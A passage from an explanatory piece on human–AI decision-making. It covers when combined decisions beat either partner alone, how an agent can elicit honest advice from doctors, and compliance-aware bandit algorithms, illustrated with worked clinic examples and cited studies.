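| The better of humans or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

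Only 171 of the newer results also tested the AI alone, so the second comparison uses a small part of the evidence. The researchers checked their AI agents' work on samples of just 30 papers at each stage. Still, in both analyses, AI usually improved human performance, and the combination usually did worse than the better partner alone.

These losses don't show that the humans lacked useful information. As explained earlier, the best advice-conditioned policy never does worse than the human or the algorithm alone, so a combination that does worse is using its information badly, for example because people reject good recommendations and accept poor ones. The average measures only how well the combinations in these experiments worked, and an agent that made the best use of human advice could do better. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although this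 is only a correlation across very different studies.

In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions with the help of different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. Because the human makes the final decision, the experiment tests how to advise a person, not how well an agent could use a person's advice.

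### Getting an honest and careful answer

An expert with useful information may not share it. Laurendeau and colleagues worry that people who can't enforce their choices will stop thinking carefully about them. They note that no trial has yet offered patients the choice between their preferred treatment and a random one at every stage of a long treatment.

People may also change their answers once they know how the agent uses them. Suppose the clinic's doctor has an accuracy of 0.1 but trusts their own judgement, and the agent always gives the treatment the doctor didn't recommend. If the doctor answers honestly, the recovery rate is 0.635. A doctor who works out the rule can get the treatment they want by recommending the other one, and the rate drops to 0.515.

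With two treatments, a doctor who cares only about getting their preferred treatment has no reason to lie as long as asking for a treatment never makes it less likely. This holds for an agent that sometimes follows the doctor and otherwise gives everyone the drug, but an agent that reverses the doctor's choices gives the doctor a reason to lie. Following the doctor at least half the time would remove that reason, but even at exactly half, the recovery rate would be only 0.575, less than the 0.60 the agent could get without asking. The large gains from reversing advice in the casino and physician examples therefore depend on people not knowing the agent's rule or not acting on that knowledge.

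An agent's recommendation can also influence the human's answer. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5 per cent after seeing it. To get the judge's independent opinion, a system should therefore record it before showing its recommendation.

Leaving some decisions to the human gives them a reason to keep thinking. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm sometimes make no recommendation, which forces the person to decide. This is most useful where the person knows better than the algorithm, but it also produces decisions the algorithm hasn't influenced. In the clinic, suppose the doctor's accuracy is 0.6, so the agent normally treats everyone. If the doctor decided for a random tenth of patients, about one fewer patient per thousand would recover, or more than one fewer if the doctor were less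 accurate. The clinic could use the results to check whether the doctor had improved.

Initiation regimes avoid the problem by not asking the doctor again after the algorithm takes over, so they can't use the doctor's later opinions. The trial that Laurendeau and colleagues designed to find the best such regime also needs more groups of patients than a conventional trial. For K successive decisions between two treatments, it needs 2^(K+1) − 1 groups instead of 2^K, so five decisions require 63 groups instead of 32.

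### Learning from whether people comply

An agent can sometimes learn what people think without asking, by observing whether they follow its recommendations. If a doctor refuses to prescribe a recommended drug, the refusal may reflect something the doctor has seen. The refusal is a real decision that affects the patient, unlike a stated intention.

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study an algorithm that recommends a treatment and then sees which treatment the patient actually took. They point out that doctors and researchers often can't overrule people for practical or ethical reasons, so the experiments needed to learn from intentions may be impossible. Compliance data are often easy to get. The algorithm can use them in three ways when it updates its estimates:

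- It can credit each result to the treatment it recommended, and ignore what the patient did.
- It can credit the result to the treatment the patient took.
- It can count only the cases in which the patient followed the recommendation.

Crediting the treatment a patient took works well if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If many patients ignore the recommendations, this method still measures the treatment's effect directly, while the first method mixes patients who took the treatment with patients who didn't.

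But the second and third methods can also fail badly. Suppose a treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Half the patients are rich, start with a wellbeing of 1 and always take the treatment. The other half are poor, start at 0 and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. If the algorithm recommends the treatment to everyone, everyone takes it and their average wellbeing is (0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. If the algorithm advises everyone against the treatment, only the poor patients go without it, and they average 0. The treatment therefore looks beneficial, and counting only patients who follow the recommendation gives the same averages. The algorithm will keep recommending a harmful treatment however much data it collects.

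Crediting each outcome to the algorithm's recommendation gives the right answer. Average wellbeing is 0.25 if the algorithm recommends the treatment and (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375 if it recommends against it. This method keeps the usual guarantees for bandit algorithms, since hidden differences between patients don't confound the algorithm's own choices.

Della Penna and colleagues therefore run all three methods side by side and let a fourth algorithm learn which works best. This still gives a guarantee against steadily growing losses, but a weaker one, because the algorithm spends time testing the poorer methods. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, it achieved 9.2 more survivals than random treatment. A second version, which uses compliance only when a standard algorithm is unsure, achieved 8.9. The best algorithm that ignored compliance achieved 7.9, about one fewer than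 either version.

People may also depart from recommendations for reasons already in the data. One doctor might ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a single predictor can be close to the best choice for all such doctors if each one uses a simple rule based on recorded characteristics. The guarantee weakens for doctors who rarely follow the score, and it doesn't cover a doctor who departs from the score because of something nobody recorded.

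The agent sees whether the doctor complies only after it has made its recommendation, which is too late for that decision but can help if the patient returns. Suppose each patient in the invented clinic has two attacks of the same severity, and the agent recommends the drug for everyone at the first. A doctor with q = 0.9 who ignores the recommendation withholds the drug mostly from mild patients. If the agent takes over at the second attack and repeats the doctor's choices, the recovery rate is 0.635. If the doctor instead accepts half of the recommendations without thinking, a refusal is just as informative but less common, and the recovery rate at the second attack falls to 0.6175.
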